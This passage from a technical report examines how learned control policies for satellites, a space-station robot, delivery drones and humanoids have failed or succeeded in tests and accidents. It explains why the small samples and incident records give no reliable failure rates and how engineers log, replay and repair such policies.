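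The error figures also depend on the gyroscope, which measures rotation. InnoCube has no star tracker, so the software estimated its attitude by adding up the measured rotations from the start of each manoeuvre. An uncorrected gyroscope error of 0.01 degrees a second would turn the satellite 1.2 degrees off target in two minutes, while the telemetry still showed no error. The results show that the policy can bring the estimated error close to zero, but they don't show where the satellite was actually pointing.

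### What the simulator had left out

The wheels behaved worse in orbit than in the simulator. After the computer switched them on, each wheel could take up to about 20 seconds to respond to commands, and the delay differed from wheel to wheel. On 8 December, one wheel twice failed to respond for several seconds near zero speed, and then its speed jumped. In that test, the policy took 132 seconds to settle. In another test, a wheel's measured speed jumped by about 185 rpm but the satellite's attitude did not change, so the reading was false.

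None of this was in the training. The second network would have kept the wheels out of the troublesome speed range, but without it they started from rest, in the middle of that range. The policy still worked, probably in part because the satellite turns slowly. If a wheel doesn't respond for ten seconds, the satellite just finishes its turn late, whereas a quadrotor with an unresponsive motor would crash.

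The satellite was also more magnetic than expected, so the Earth's field kept turning it. The team planned to cancel this magnetism with two sets of magnetorquers, but dropped the software update needed to use both for safety reasons. One set could cancel only about three quarters of the magnetism on the worst axis. The retraining had included errors of up to 25% in this correction, which was just enough to cover the remainder.

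### A robot inside the space station

A test on the International Space Station is more informative about fallbacks, because one had to take over. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the US Naval Research Laboratory flew NASA's Astrobee with a learned policy on 27 May 2025. Astrobee is a cube about 30 centimetres wide that uses fans to fly inside the station. The policy receives the robot's speed, its rotation and its distance from a target position and orientation, and outputs a force and a torque. The rest of Astrobee's software stayed the same.

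*Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes the training, which used 10,000 simulated robots at once and a curriculum of 22 levels. At the first level, every robot had to reach the same point without turning. Later levels varied the target, the orientation and finally the robot's mass. The mass varied by up to 1.5 kilograms from the normal 9.1 because the team did not know whether the robot would be carrying equipment when deployed.

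A policy trained without the curriculum reached the target in about 10% of simulated tests, while the policy that later flew, which was trained with it, succeeded in 92%. Success meant ending within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of the target, which are Astrobee's normal tolerances. Those tolerances are fairly loose for moves of half a metre, but the policy still failed 8% of tests in the same simulator used for training.

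On the ground, the team tested the policy on a copy of the robot that floated on air over a granite table, where it could slide and turn but could not move up and down or tip over. In a 30-centimetre move, the robot drifted sideways and turned when it should not have, but ended within the tolerances. It also completed the undocking move with and without a robotic arm attached, which supports training the policy with varied mass.

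In orbit, the team had about seven minutes and completed eight manoeuvres: undocking, two 20-degree rotations, a half-metre move, and two approaches, each followed by a docking attempt. The first docking attempt failed. When the robot's position error exceeded a limit, its error-checking software switched from the policy to Astrobee's standard controller, which held the robot still. An operator then started a second attempt, and the robot docked while the station had no signal to the ground.

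This is a rare example of a fallback controller taking over from a learned policy in orbit. Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause of the failure but suspect that the robot misjudged its position. If so, the standard controller could also have gone wrong if the error had lasted, because it relies on the same position estimate.

The policy was less accurate than the standard controller in simulation and on the granite table. The published comparison from the station uses a simulation of the standard controller, so the two never flew the same manoeuvre there under the same conditions. The real robot also behaved differently from the policy's own simulation, stopping short of the half-metre mark when undocking, though still within the tolerance.

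### Testing in stages before launch

Because time in orbit is so scarce, engineers try to find as many faults as possible on the ground. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, set out a sequence in which each stage adds something real:

1. A simple simulation with textbook physics, which is fast enough for thousands of runs and for automated searches for failures.
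2. A more detailed simulation of the particular spacecraft.
3. Processor-in-the-loop tests, in which the policy runs on the flight processor while another computer simulates the spacecraft.
4. Hardware-in-the-loop tests, which add real parts such as the attitude control board and reaction wheels.
5. Tests in which robot arms, drones or air-bearing tables imitate the motion in space. These are most useful for cameras and for physical contact.
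6. A test in orbit.

Tests at every stage must let the policy's commands affect its later inputs. Engineers have often tested spacecraft software by feeding it recorded data, which shows that the program runs and how long it takes. But if a policy turns a satellite slightly too far, the recorded data doesn't change, so the test can't show whether the policy would correct the error or increase it.

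Hobbs and colleagues tried the sequence on a small satellite that had to point a sensor in a given direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. A learned policy chose where to point, and conventional software carried out the turns. After thousands of simple simulations, the team ran ten processor-in-the-loop and eight hardware-in-the-loop tests. They skipped the fifth stage because the policy did not use a camera.

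The processor-in-the-loop tests revealed two problems that were easy to fix on the ground. The policy sent new commands before the satellite had settled from the previous ones, and the program calculated the pointing commands incorrectly.

In orbit, the satellite avoided the Sun as intended, and its attitude mostly stayed within 5 degrees of the ground results. The researchers made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. The close agreement is good evidence that their models of the satellite were accurate, but they had not predicted the flight. They say an exact prediction would be nearly impossible, because nobody knows the starting state precisely enough days or weeks ahead.

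They also applied a monitor called BetterNet to the flight data. It uses the values inside the policy's network to estimate whether the satellite will meet its pointing requirements. The estimate began to fall about 900 seconds into the test, and the satellite missed a requirement at about 1,250 seconds, so an operator would have had almost six minutes' warning. However, this was a single event, and the policy was correctly turning the satellite away from its target because the Sun was too close. The test does not show how often BetterNet would raise a false alarm or miss a real failure.

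### Seven attempts to track the Moon

Another small satellite showed that ground tests do not catch everything. In *Learning in Orbit*, Lupu, Grauer and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to find the Moon in thermal camera images. Only this perception step was learned; a Kalman filter smoothed the Moon's position in the image, and conventional software turned the satellite towards the Moon.

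The network learned its task on board from 40 images that people on the ground had labelled. Sending the labels took 172 kilobytes, compared with 6.5 megabytes for a set of new weights. Training took about 13 minutes and worked well, but the first five attempts to track the Moon did not work well. The table shows the average distance between the commanded point and the centre of the 640-by-512-pixel image during the first three minutes.

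| Run | Settings | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2025 | Original | Program crashed |
| 10 December | Original | 168 pixels |
| 6 January 2026 | Original | 200 pixels |
| 9 January | Fresher images | 580 pixels |
| 10 January | Gain cut from 2 to 1, two images a second, smoothing added | 177 pixels |
| 26 January | Gain cut to 0.5, smoothing removed | 7 pixels |
| 30 January | Same as 26 January | 14 pixels |

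The gain determines how far the satellite turns in response to an error. The team had mistakenly set it to 2, so if the Moon was 10 pixels off centre, the software commanded a turn of 20 pixels. The camera software also kept up to four images in a queue, so at one image a second, the satellite was reacting to where the Moon had been several seconds earlier.

A simple calculation shows why the gain had to go below 1. Suppose the satellite completes each turn in one step but always uses the image from the step before, and the Moon starts 10 pixels off centre. With a gain of 2, the error goes to −10, −30, −10 and then 50, and the swings keep growing. With a gain of 1, it goes to 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and 10, and the cycle repeats. With a gain of 0.5, it goes to 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25 and 0, and soon shrinks towards zero. The real satellite was more complicated, but the three settings had much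 the same effect.

The neural network caused only the small wobble that remained in the last two runs, because it drew the edge of the Moon slightly differently each time. The large errors came from the ordinary software around it. The network's accuracy score was above 0.9 out of 1 after training, but this high score did not reveal those errors.

One serious fault appeared on the ground, when the computer in a test copy of the satellite lost power about 30 seconds into training. The engineers had already tested the power supply with a program that repeatedly multiplied matrices, which used more power on average than the real training. But the training caused short spikes in demand that the supply could not meet. They solved the problem by running the computer in 15-watt mode instead of 20-watt mode.

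After six and twelve months in orbit, checks of every stored file found no corruption. But the storage drive had been on for only about 45 hours in that year, and the satellite's low orbit exposed it to little radiation. Engineers had estimated from earlier proton-beam tests that such a drive had a 10% chance of failing permanently within two years.

### Why these runs give no failure rate

The results cannot be added together because each team counted something different. Success meant being within 1 degree of the target for InnoCube, and within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees for Astrobee. The Moon-tracking failures did not involve a learned control policy.

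Even taken separately, the samples are very small. InnoCube's 16 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 17% if they were independent, but they took place on only five days, with the same satellite and the same wheels. If each day's conditions largely determined the results, five successful days would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The published manoeuvres also total less than an hour of control, which is almost no evidence of reliability over a mission of several months.

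Astrobee completed seven of its eight manoeuvres, which gives a 95% interval of 53 to 98% for its success rate. The one failure is consistent with the simulated results, because a policy that fails 8% of the time has about an even chance of failing at least once in eight attempts. However, eight attempts are too few to rule out a much better or much worse policy.

The runs show that small frozen policies can work on weak flight computers and tolerate some faults absent from their training. Other engineers can also use the individual failures to check their own systems for wheels that start late, old camera images and wrong gains.

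### Drones under jamming

Drones that keep flying after jamming cuts their radio link could provide much larger samples than satellites, but comparable public records of such flights are hard to find. Military users have good reasons to keep their failures secret, and makers benefit from publicising successes.

The closest drone results in the research literature do not come from tests under real jamming. The Abu Dhabi racing drone flew without outside help around a track with marked gates, and Zongo and Wei fed false satellite positions to drones in a simulation. Neither result shows how often a drone flown by a learned policy would get through real interference over unfamiliar ground.

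A drone advertised as autonomous may also have no learned control policy. If a network estimates the drone's position from camera images and a conventional autopilot flies it, a successful flight is evidence about learned perception, as it was for the Moon-tracking satellite. If the drone only holds its course until the link returns, the flight may provide no evidence about learning.

How flights are counted matters as much as how many there are. Suppose a maker launches 100 drones. Forty meet no jamming and all complete the flight. The other 60 lose their link to jamming, and 30 of them complete the flight. The maker can truthfully report a 70% success rate, although the rate under jamming is only 50%. If 15 of the 30 drones that failed vanished without a trace, and the maker leaves them out because their fate is unknown, the success rate under jamming appears to be 67%.

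Independent evaluators would therefore have to count every launch, record whether jamming occurred, and treat a missing drone as a failure unless they learn otherwise. They should also record whether an operator regained control during the flight.

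## Accident and incident reports

The public knows more about the failures of delivery drones than about those of military drones, because delivery drones crash in front of witnesses and, in the United States, an independent agency can investigate. Public reports seldom state whether a learned component played a part, so the cases below show how autonomous machines fail but can't be used to estimate how often learned policies fail.

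The main series of cases involves Amazon's MK30 delivery drone. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, it takes off vertically on six propellers and then cruises on its wings at up to 73 miles an hour. It drops a package from about 13 feet above the customer's yard and climbs away. Amazon advertises a perception system that detects and avoids obstacles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has not mentioned a neural network in any cause it has published for the accidents below.

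| Date and place | What happened | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2024, Oregon test range | Two drones cut their motors in the air and fell | Wrong altitude after a software update |
| 21 February 2025, same range | A drone hit a cart, landed, rose again and crashed | Failure to keep clear of the cart |
| 1 October 2025, Tolleson, Arizona | Two drones hit the same crane | None given in the NTSB's factual reports |
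| 18 November 2025, Waco, Texas | A drone hit an internet cable while climbing | The NTSB did not investigate |
| 4 February 2026, Richardson, Texas | A drone hit an apartment building | Still unknown a week later |
| 20 November 2026, Huntington Woods, Michigan | A drone hit a cable while climbing and crashed onto a garage | The NTSB was still gathering information days later |

### Two drones that shut down in the air

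*Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (Claims Journal, 2025) reports Bloomberg's investigation of the December crashes. The first drone had dropped its package and was coming in to land when it cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres). Four minutes later, another drone did the same at 183 feet. A fall from 66 metres takes about four seconds, so even an operator who was watching would have had almost no time to restart the motors.

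The software on Amazon's MK30 drones cut the motors in the air because it had the wrong altitude. Cutting them would have been correct after landing. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB record for one of the crashes, gives the cause as an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update".

Accounts differ on whether rain triggered the error. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the drones were flying through light rain and that the update had made their lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, more prone to errors in rain. But FLYING reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's copy of the report lists the weather as suitable for visual flight, which doesn't rule out light rain.

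The final report is the better authority, so rain is not an established cause. If rain had caused the crashes, Amazon could have grounded the drones only in wet weather until it fixed the software, but if it was dry, the software could have failed on any day. Amazon also found that dust in Arizona could, in "extremely rare cases", lead to wrong altitude data. It paused deliveries in January 2025 to address this and resumed them in April.

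A second dispute is about squat switches, metal prongs that push in when a drone touches the ground. The previous model, the MK27, had two of them as well as lidar. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said that the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of these three sensors agreed. Amazon removed the switches for the MK30. It called the report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that the old system would have prevented an accident. It also said that it had found other ways to do what the switches did and that the MK30 was safer than earlier models.

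The critics have the better argument about this fault, because if the lidar had wrongly indicated a landing while both switches were still extended, the vote would have been two to one against cutting the motors. Amazon is right that this does not make the MK27 safer overall, because switches can fail too. A switch jammed with mud and a faulty lidar reading could together outvote the working switch. Amazon later said that it had combined several sensor inputs so that a single bad lidar reading could no longer cause an accident. The vote works on the same principle. Amazon declined to describe how the new system works.

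### A contingency landing that went wrong

The MK30's fallback is a "safe contingent landing". If the drone meets bad weather, an obstacle or other air traffic, or if several systems fail, it switches to vertical flight, searches for a clear spot and lands there.

The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on the February 2025 accident describes a test of this fallback. Amazon staff had put a cart in the delivery area. While the MK30 hovered there, an employee deliberately flew another drone above it. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, but hit the cart and came to rest beside it. It then made an unplanned vertical climb, began to oscillate and crashed.

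The drone had hazards above and below it, and it moved into the lower one while avoiding the upper one. A safety filter with several limits can likewise violate one limit while enforcing another. The test exposed the fault at a closed range rather than on a customer's property.

The NTSB attributed the accident to the drone's failure to keep clear of the obstacle, followed by a loss of control. This does not explain why a drone that had already landed took off again. In December, two drones had shut down in flight as if they were on the ground. That fault and the one in February, when a drone on the ground climbed as if it were still in flight, both concern the change between flying and landing, but no published finding connects them.

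The NTSB's form suits a piloted aircraft better than an autonomous one. It lists the remote pilot's age, licences and estimated 800 flight hours, but no software version. The NTSB also filed the accident under "Aircraft control - Pilot", although the drone had detected the traffic and started the descent. Researchers could therefore find this accident when they search the database for pilot errors but miss it when they search for software faults. The investigators did not visit the site, and the account of the flight comes from Amazon.

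### Two drones and one crane

The crane collisions took place on a clear, calm morning. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that copies the board's records, gives enough detail for a timeline:

- **06:58:** Amazon's ground crew scans the surrounding rooftops and finds no obstruction.
- **07:30 to 08:00:** Workers erect a mobile crane about 1.25 miles from the drones' base.
- **09:49:** A drone on a route planned at about 200 feet hits the boom, which reaches about 197 feet.
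- **09:56:** Another drone leaves the base and follows much the same route.
- **09:58:** It hits the crane too, while the crane operator is still dealing with the first collision.

Amazon's crews scanned twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The crane went up soon after the morning scan, nearly two hours before the first collision. The scan may have been accurate, but the flight plan relied on the skyline staying the same until midday.

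The height of the impacts is uncertain. The crane operator estimated 150 to 165 feet, but the first drone's last recorded altitude was about 200 feet. NTSB Reports also gives flight data for the other drone, which dropped from about 200 feet to 60 in four seconds. FLYING notes that it is unclear whether the drop happened before the impact. The data ends about 160 feet beyond the crane in the direction of flight, which is consistent with a fall after the collision but does not prove it.

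The second Amazon drone left the base seven minutes after the first one's data stopped, and it flew into the same obstacle. Identical machines with the same software and map will often fail in the same place, so these two crashes are not independent evidence about how often the drones fail.

CNA's *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* reports Amazon's response the next day. After an internal review, the company was "confident that there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology". Amazon still added more visual inspections for cranes and other moving obstructions. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem.

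Both could be right. If Amazon never intended the MK30 to detect a crane while cruising, each drone may have worked as designed even though the system of drones, maps and inspections failed. But such a design limit is hard to reconcile with Amazon's advertising of the drone's obstacle avoidance, and the company has not publicly explained why the perception system did not prevent the collisions.

### Cables and an apartment building

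The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable* describes a video of the Waco incident. As the drone climbed from a customer's yard, one propeller caught an overhead cable. The motors then shut down, and the drone made a controlled descent. An Amazon spokesperson said "This was not a crash" and that the drone had made a safe contingent landing as designed. Nobody was hurt, which is some evidence in favour of the fallback, although the drone needed it only because it had failed to avoid the cable.

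A year later, a drone had the same kind of collision just after making a delivery in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit. The customer told a local station, in an account carried by CNN, that he watched the drone rise underneath a fibre-optic cable. The cable knocked off a propeller, and the drone wobbled out of control and crashed onto a neighbour's garage. It also became entangled in power lines, according to a preliminary Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) report cited by Mint. No published finding explains why this drone crashed while the earlier one landed under control.

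Amazon claims that the MK30 can avoid obstacles as thin as clotheslines. Thin cables are hard to detect with a camera. At a distance of 10 metres, a cable 1 centimetre thick covers about 0.06 degrees, which is less than one pixel in an image that is 1,000 pixels wide and spans 90 degrees. This difficulty has not been established as a cause of either accident.

It would not explain the Richardson crash, in which the obstacle was an apartment building. A witness quoted in AVweb's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building* thought the drone moved slowly towards the building before pieces fell off. A wrong position estimate, a failed sensor or a badly chosen landing spot could produce such a flight. UAS Vision's *Amazon Delivery Drone Crashes in North Texas* reported about a week later that the cause was still unknown.

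In the best-documented accidents, the failure arose where one part of the system relied on another. The software that cut the motors relied on the altitude reading, and the route past the crane relied on a scan that was almost three hours old. Engineers who tested each part separately might have found nothing wrong. The same was true of the Moon-tracking satellite. Its neural network worked well, but old images and a wrong gain sent the camera off target.

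Operator error can also cause accidents. In a 2023 accident with an older Amazon drone, listed in Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 347993* (2023), the NTSB found that the operator had used an insufficiently charged battery. No improvement to a learned policy would have prevented this accident, but a battery check before take-off might have.

### Why 6,000 flights a day do not give a crash rate

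After the Michigan crash, Amazon released a figure that could help calculate how often its drones crash. CNN and Mint reported it as nearly 6,000 flights a day, but Michigan Public's *After drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop, federal regulators are gathering information* (2026) reported it as almost 6,000 packages a day. These are the same only if every flight delivers exactly one package.

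The figure of 6,000 flights a day also can't apply to the whole year, because the drones would then have made about 1.9 million flights between 1 January and the crash on 20 November. Amazon said that its drones had delivered "hundreds of thousands" of packages in 2026, which means fewer than a million. The service must have grown during the year, so multiplying the daily figure by the number of days would make the drones look at least about twice as safe as they were.

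The number of crashes is even less certain. If the Richardson and Huntington Woods crashes were the only two in 2026, the rate would be one in 100,000 flights assuming 200,000 flights, or one in 500,000 assuming a million. Two crashes are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. With 500,000 flights, they would be compatible with any true rate from about one in 2 million to one in 69,000. If eight more crashes went unreported, the best estimate would be five times higher.

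A proper calculation would need:

- the number of flights in each month, by software version and type of area;
- every crash and every missing drone in the same period;
- a fixed rule on whether an incident like the one in Waco counts;
- a finding, for each failure, on whether a learned component contributed.

With only the first three, an analyst could calculate the drone's crash rate but not the learned component's failure rate.

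Amazon could quickly provide strong evidence if it published complete records. About 300,000 flights without a crash, or 50 days of flying at the current pace, would show with 95% confidence that fewer than one flight in 100,000 ends in a crash. Amazon wants to deliver 500 million packages a year by drone by the end of 2030. At one crash per 100,000 deliveries, that would mean 5,000 crashes a year.

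### Humanoid mishaps

Much less is public about incidents involving humanoid robots. A Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint mentions two mishaps that went viral in 2026. One robot danced uncontrollably at a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. The article gives no cause for either.

Several causes are possible, because a dancing robot may follow a fixed script, an operator's commands or a learned policy that keeps it balanced while it copies a recorded movement. If the child stood within reach of a planned kick, the policy may have worked correctly, and the fault would lie in the staging or in the lack of a sensor to detect people.

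Investigators could narrow down the cause of the kick if the robot had saved its commands, the policy's outputs and the actual joint movements. A kick that appears in the commands points to the script or the operator. One that first appears in the policy's outputs points to the policy or its sensor readings, and one that appears only in the joint movements points to the hardware. Video shows only the movement, so investigators can't use it to tell these causes apart. It also may not show why nobody stopped the robot sooner. One possible reason is that cutting the power can make a humanoid fall on someone.

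Humanoid makers told the Journal that they knew of no one who had been seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid robot. This is weak evidence of safety, because the makers have a commercial interest in the answer and few humanoids work close to people so far. At a car-parts factory, for example, robots from the American company Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage.

### What the records leave out

US law requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident, but minor events can fall below its threshold, and it classed the Waco cable strike as a "non-action event". The FAA investigated that strike after Amazon reported it. NASA runs a separate system that collects reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and it has published a set of 50 reports about drones. It warns that its totals are only minimums. If 881 people each report a different deviation from course, at least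 881 occurred, but nobody knows how many went unreported. NASA considers the written accounts more valuable than the totals because they explain what happened and why. Such accounts require someone to notice the problem, and often nobody is watching a drone that flies out of sight.

Other databases rely on the news or on volunteers. The Aviation Safety Network lets users add accidents. Its *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 277409* covers an accident during an Amazon test in February 2022 and is based only on news reports, social media or unofficial sources.

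The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI incident monitor that uses news articles and AI-generated summaries. OECD's *Amazon AI Delivery Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building, Causing Property Damage* (2026) mentions a small grass fire in Richardson, but the fire department reported no fire. The monitor appears to list the December 2024 crashes twice, in OECD's *Amazon Halts Drone Deliveries After Crashes* (2025) and, four months later, in OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025). The later entry attributes the crashes to an "AI malfunction" and repeats the disputed account of the rain.

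The monitor classed the Richardson crash as an AI incident before anyone knew the cause, because the drone delivers packages autonomously. By that standard, a crash caused by an uncharged battery could also count. The monitor can help researchers find cases, including robot accidents outside aviation, but the number of entries doesn't measure how often AI fails.

Accident reports can make a machine look more or less reliable than it is, depending on which flights and crashes they cover. Amazon's test drones have collided with each other and set a field on fire, but the company says it pushes aircraft to their limits at its test site, so these accidents probably overstate the risk of an ordinary delivery. Once drones are in service, a crash in a suburb quickly leads to videos and interviews, but one in an empty field may go unnoticed.

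The records may also be biased towards causes that leave physical evidence. After a crash, investigators can find a broken propeller or measure the charge left in a battery, but they can find a neural network's wrong output only if the onboard computer saved it and the data survived. Without that data, an accident caused by a learned policy could be recorded as a collision with an obstacle.

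## Diagnosing and repairing a policy that cannot be patched remotely

After a failure, engineers have to find the part of the machine that caused it, change that part, check that the change caused no other problems, and install the new version on every copy of the machine. They can do much of this remotely if the robot is connected. If it works out of contact, they have only the evidence its onboard computer saved, and someone may have to travel to the robot to install the repair.

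### What the robot has to record

PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, logs sensor readings, internal states such as processor load and estimated attitude, and text messages from the software, according to PX4's *ULog File Format*. By default, it starts recording when the operator arms the motors and stops at disarming, according to PX4's *Logging*. It therefore doesn't record a sensor fault during warm-up unless engineers set the logger to start earlier.

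To reconstruct a learned policy's decision, engineers also need:

- the exact numbers the network received, after any scaling or filtering, and the numbers it put out;
- a fingerprint of the weights file, to confirm which version was running;
- the policy's memory, if it has one, and the random numbers behind any action it chose partly by chance;
- the time of every sensor reading and every command.

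Logging a policy's inputs and outputs takes little space if the policy doesn't use a camera. Recording 24 inputs and 4 outputs as 32-bit numbers 500 times a second produces about 200 megabytes an hour. Adding uncompressed 8-bit grey images of 640 by 480 pixels, at 90 a second, would produce about 100 gigabytes more an hour. The robot can instead keep only the last minute of images, about 1.7 gigabytes, and save it permanently when a monitor raises an alarm or the robot falls. It should also save an occasional minute at random, because some failures trigger no alarm and engineers need normal runs for comparison.

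The log must survive the accident intact. *Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) describes a prototype that links each record to the previous one with a cryptographic fingerprint, so that any later change to a record breaks the chain. In tests on 103 simulated runs of a humanoid robot, the prototype detected all 412 deliberate corruptions and needed 1.72% more storage than a plain log. In every run, replaying the log reproduced the robot's final record of objects and their relations, but this doesn't show that anyone could reproduce the robot's movements as exactly.

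A logger can also cause a crash. On 7 February 2023, a customer's Freefly Astro drone crashed when its flight controller locked up. Freefly's *Astro SB006* (2023) traces the crash to a bad electrical connection at the memory card. A bug sent the card's driver into an endless loop, and the software then gave the logging task priority over flight control. According to Freefly's *Software Release Notes*, this priority boost was meant to capture what had gone wrong. Freefly fixed the driver and removed the boost. The fault was in conventional software, but it would also have stopped a learned policy running on the same processor.

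### Replaying the failure

In a replay, engineers feed the recorded inputs to one part of the software and check what it computes. According to PX4's *System-wide Replay*, they must identify every input to that part and log it at full rate, because gaps in the log distort the result. They can also change a setting and rerun the same flight data. ArduPilot's *Testing with Replay* describes a similar tool for another open-source autopilot. The tool puts the original and recomputed position estimates in one file for comparison.

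With a learned policy, engineers run the same weights on the recorded inputs and compare the result with the recorded output. Together with the rest of the log, this separates the main kinds of fault:

| Likely source | Evidence in the log and replay |
|---|---|
| Sensor or estimator | The policy's inputs disagree with an independent measurement, such as a second sensor or a video |
| Onboard computer | The same inputs and weights give a clearly different output in the replay |
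| Timing | The output suits the inputs, but the inputs were old or the command reached the motors late |
| Motors or body | The command was right and on time, but the machine moved differently |
| Policy | The inputs were correct and on time, the replay reproduces the bad command, and the machine carried it out |

Engineers can confirm a sensor fault by correcting the bad input and rerunning the policy. If its command becomes sensible, retraining would be the wrong repair. Retraining also won't help if the inputs were accurate but left out something essential, such as a glass outside the camera's view. That robot needs another sensor or a different viewing position.

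Exact replay is difficult in ROS 2, a widely used framework in which separate programs exchange messages. If a camera image and a motion reading arrive within a millisecond of each other, the estimator may process the image first in one run and second in the next. The small difference in its estimate could decide whether the policy passes an obstacle on the left or the right. Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues remove this variation in *One Behavior, Out of Order* (2026) by having every program read its inputs and write its outputs at fixed times. In *RSLCPP* (2026), Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues built a simulation library that gives identical results on different processors, usually without changes to the robot's source code.

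If the order of messages caused the failure, a simulator that always uses one order may never reproduce it. Engineers then need a record of when each program handled each message. *ros2probe* (2026) lists existing tools that collect this information, and itself deals with late or lost messages.

Replaying the recorded inputs can't show whether a repaired policy would have avoided the accident, because those inputs don't change in response to the new policy's actions. To test the repair, engineers have to recreate the accident in a simulator or on hardware.

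### How Boston Dynamics repairs Spot

Boston Dynamics has described how it does this for Spot, its four-legged robot. All the figures are the company's own.

Spot's earlier production controller evaluated dozens of model-based controllers at once, each with a different sequence of steps, and used the one with the highest score. Spot averaged hundreds of hours between falls with it. But when engineers changed the scoring to prevent a new kind of fall, they risked making Spot perform worse in other situations. Boston Dynamics therefore trained a policy by reinforcement learning to make the decisions that were hardest to program. A model-based controller still does the parts it handles well, so Spot's record doesn't show how reliable a network would be if it controlled the motors alone.

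The repair process has five steps:

1. Engineers recreate a fall or other mobility problem in simulation, if the simulator can reproduce it.
2. They add the case to the training set or the evaluation set and retrain the policy.
3. They test the new policy in simulation. It has to improve on the problem cases and do no worse in hundreds of scenarios that the current software already handles well.
4. An internal fleet runs the policy day and night, for a total of over 2,000 hours a week, on stairs, different floors and in simulated weather.
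5. After thousands of hours in simulation and on robots, customers receive the policy in a software update.

If engineers train a policy on a particular fall, a later success in the same case may only show that the policy has learned that case. To find out whether the repair works more widely, they need to test the policy on similar falls it has never encountered.

The fleet can measure common failures but is slow to reveal rare ones. If Spot falls once every 300 hours, the fleet would record about seven falls in a week. A policy that halves the rate would reduce this to about three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fleet would have to run each version for about seven weeks to have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement, with a 5% risk of a false positive. It would need 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of encountering a fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours.

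Boston Dynamics reports that Spot now falls less often, but gives no new rate. The process is still a good model for robots that work offline, because only the test fleet has to send back logs every day. It is weakest at the first step, because a fall that the simulator can't reproduce never becomes a training case, and the engineers have to find another way to fix the problem.

### Tracing failures to demonstrations

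A policy trained by imitation may fail because of the demonstrations it learned from. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding the demonstrations responsible. The method uses influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how a trained network would change if one training example had counted slightly more.

The engineers first run the policy a number of times and label each run as a success or a failure. For every action in those runs, they estimate how much each demonstration made that action more likely. The score of a demonstration is

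score = average over runs of R × (its total influence on the run's actions) / (number of steps),

where R is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. Suppose there are two runs, one of each kind. Demonstration A has an influence per step of 0.6 on the successful run and 0.2 on the failed one, so its score is (0.6 − 0.2)/2 = 0.2. Demonstration B has 0.1 and 0.7, which gives −0.3. The engineers would remove B and retrain. They can also score newly recorded demonstrations and add only the best.

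Agia and colleagues tested CUPID on a real robot arm with three tasks, using 25 runs to score the demonstrations and another 25 to test each retrained policy. One task was to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin, and the rest picked it up and moved it first. The researchers then changed the weight distribution inside the bin, which the robot could not see, so that sliding became unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After CUPID shifted the balance towards picking up, the success rate was 84 to 88%.

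In the second task, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, vertically if another book lay on top. It often pulled horizontally instead because most demonstrations with a white background showed a horizontal pull. CUPID identified those demonstrations, and the success rate rose from 44 to 84%. The 95% intervals, 27 to 63% and 65 to 94%, don't overlap, so this improvement is unlikely to be luck. In the third task, tying a rope in a figure of eight, CUPID raised the success rate by 38%, averaged over removing old demonstrations and selecting new ones.

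Simpler methods misidentified the cause of failure. One that favours consistent demonstrations kept the sliding ones, because picking up the bin involved more varied movements. Another compares successful runs with failed ones, so it could not work when every run failed. In the bookshelf task, it attributed failure to the stacked book instead of the background.

CUPID can only rebalance strategies that someone has demonstrated, so if nobody had demonstrated picking up the bin, the robot would have needed new demonstrations. In one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. The calculation takes about as much computing as training, and complex tasks may need up to 100 runs of the policy. Logs from the field could supply those runs, but only if the robot saved its camera images and someone can tell which runs failed.

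### Choosing a repair

Engineers don't have to change the policy to make the machine safer, and the fastest repair often leaves its weights alone.

| Repair | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower operational design domain | The failure occurs in conditions that the robot or its operator can recognise | The robot does less work |
| Rule or safety filter around the policy | Engineers can state the danger in measurable terms, such as a distance or a joint angle | It relies on correct sensor readings and may interfere with the task |
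| Weight editing with a guarantee | The network is small and the fault is a clear violation of a limit | The guarantee covers only stated inputs or a stated model |
| More or better data, then retraining | The policy lacks a skill | Any other behaviour may change |
| Retraining with a new reward or simulator | The policy has the wrong priorities or learned from wrong physics | Any other behaviour may change |

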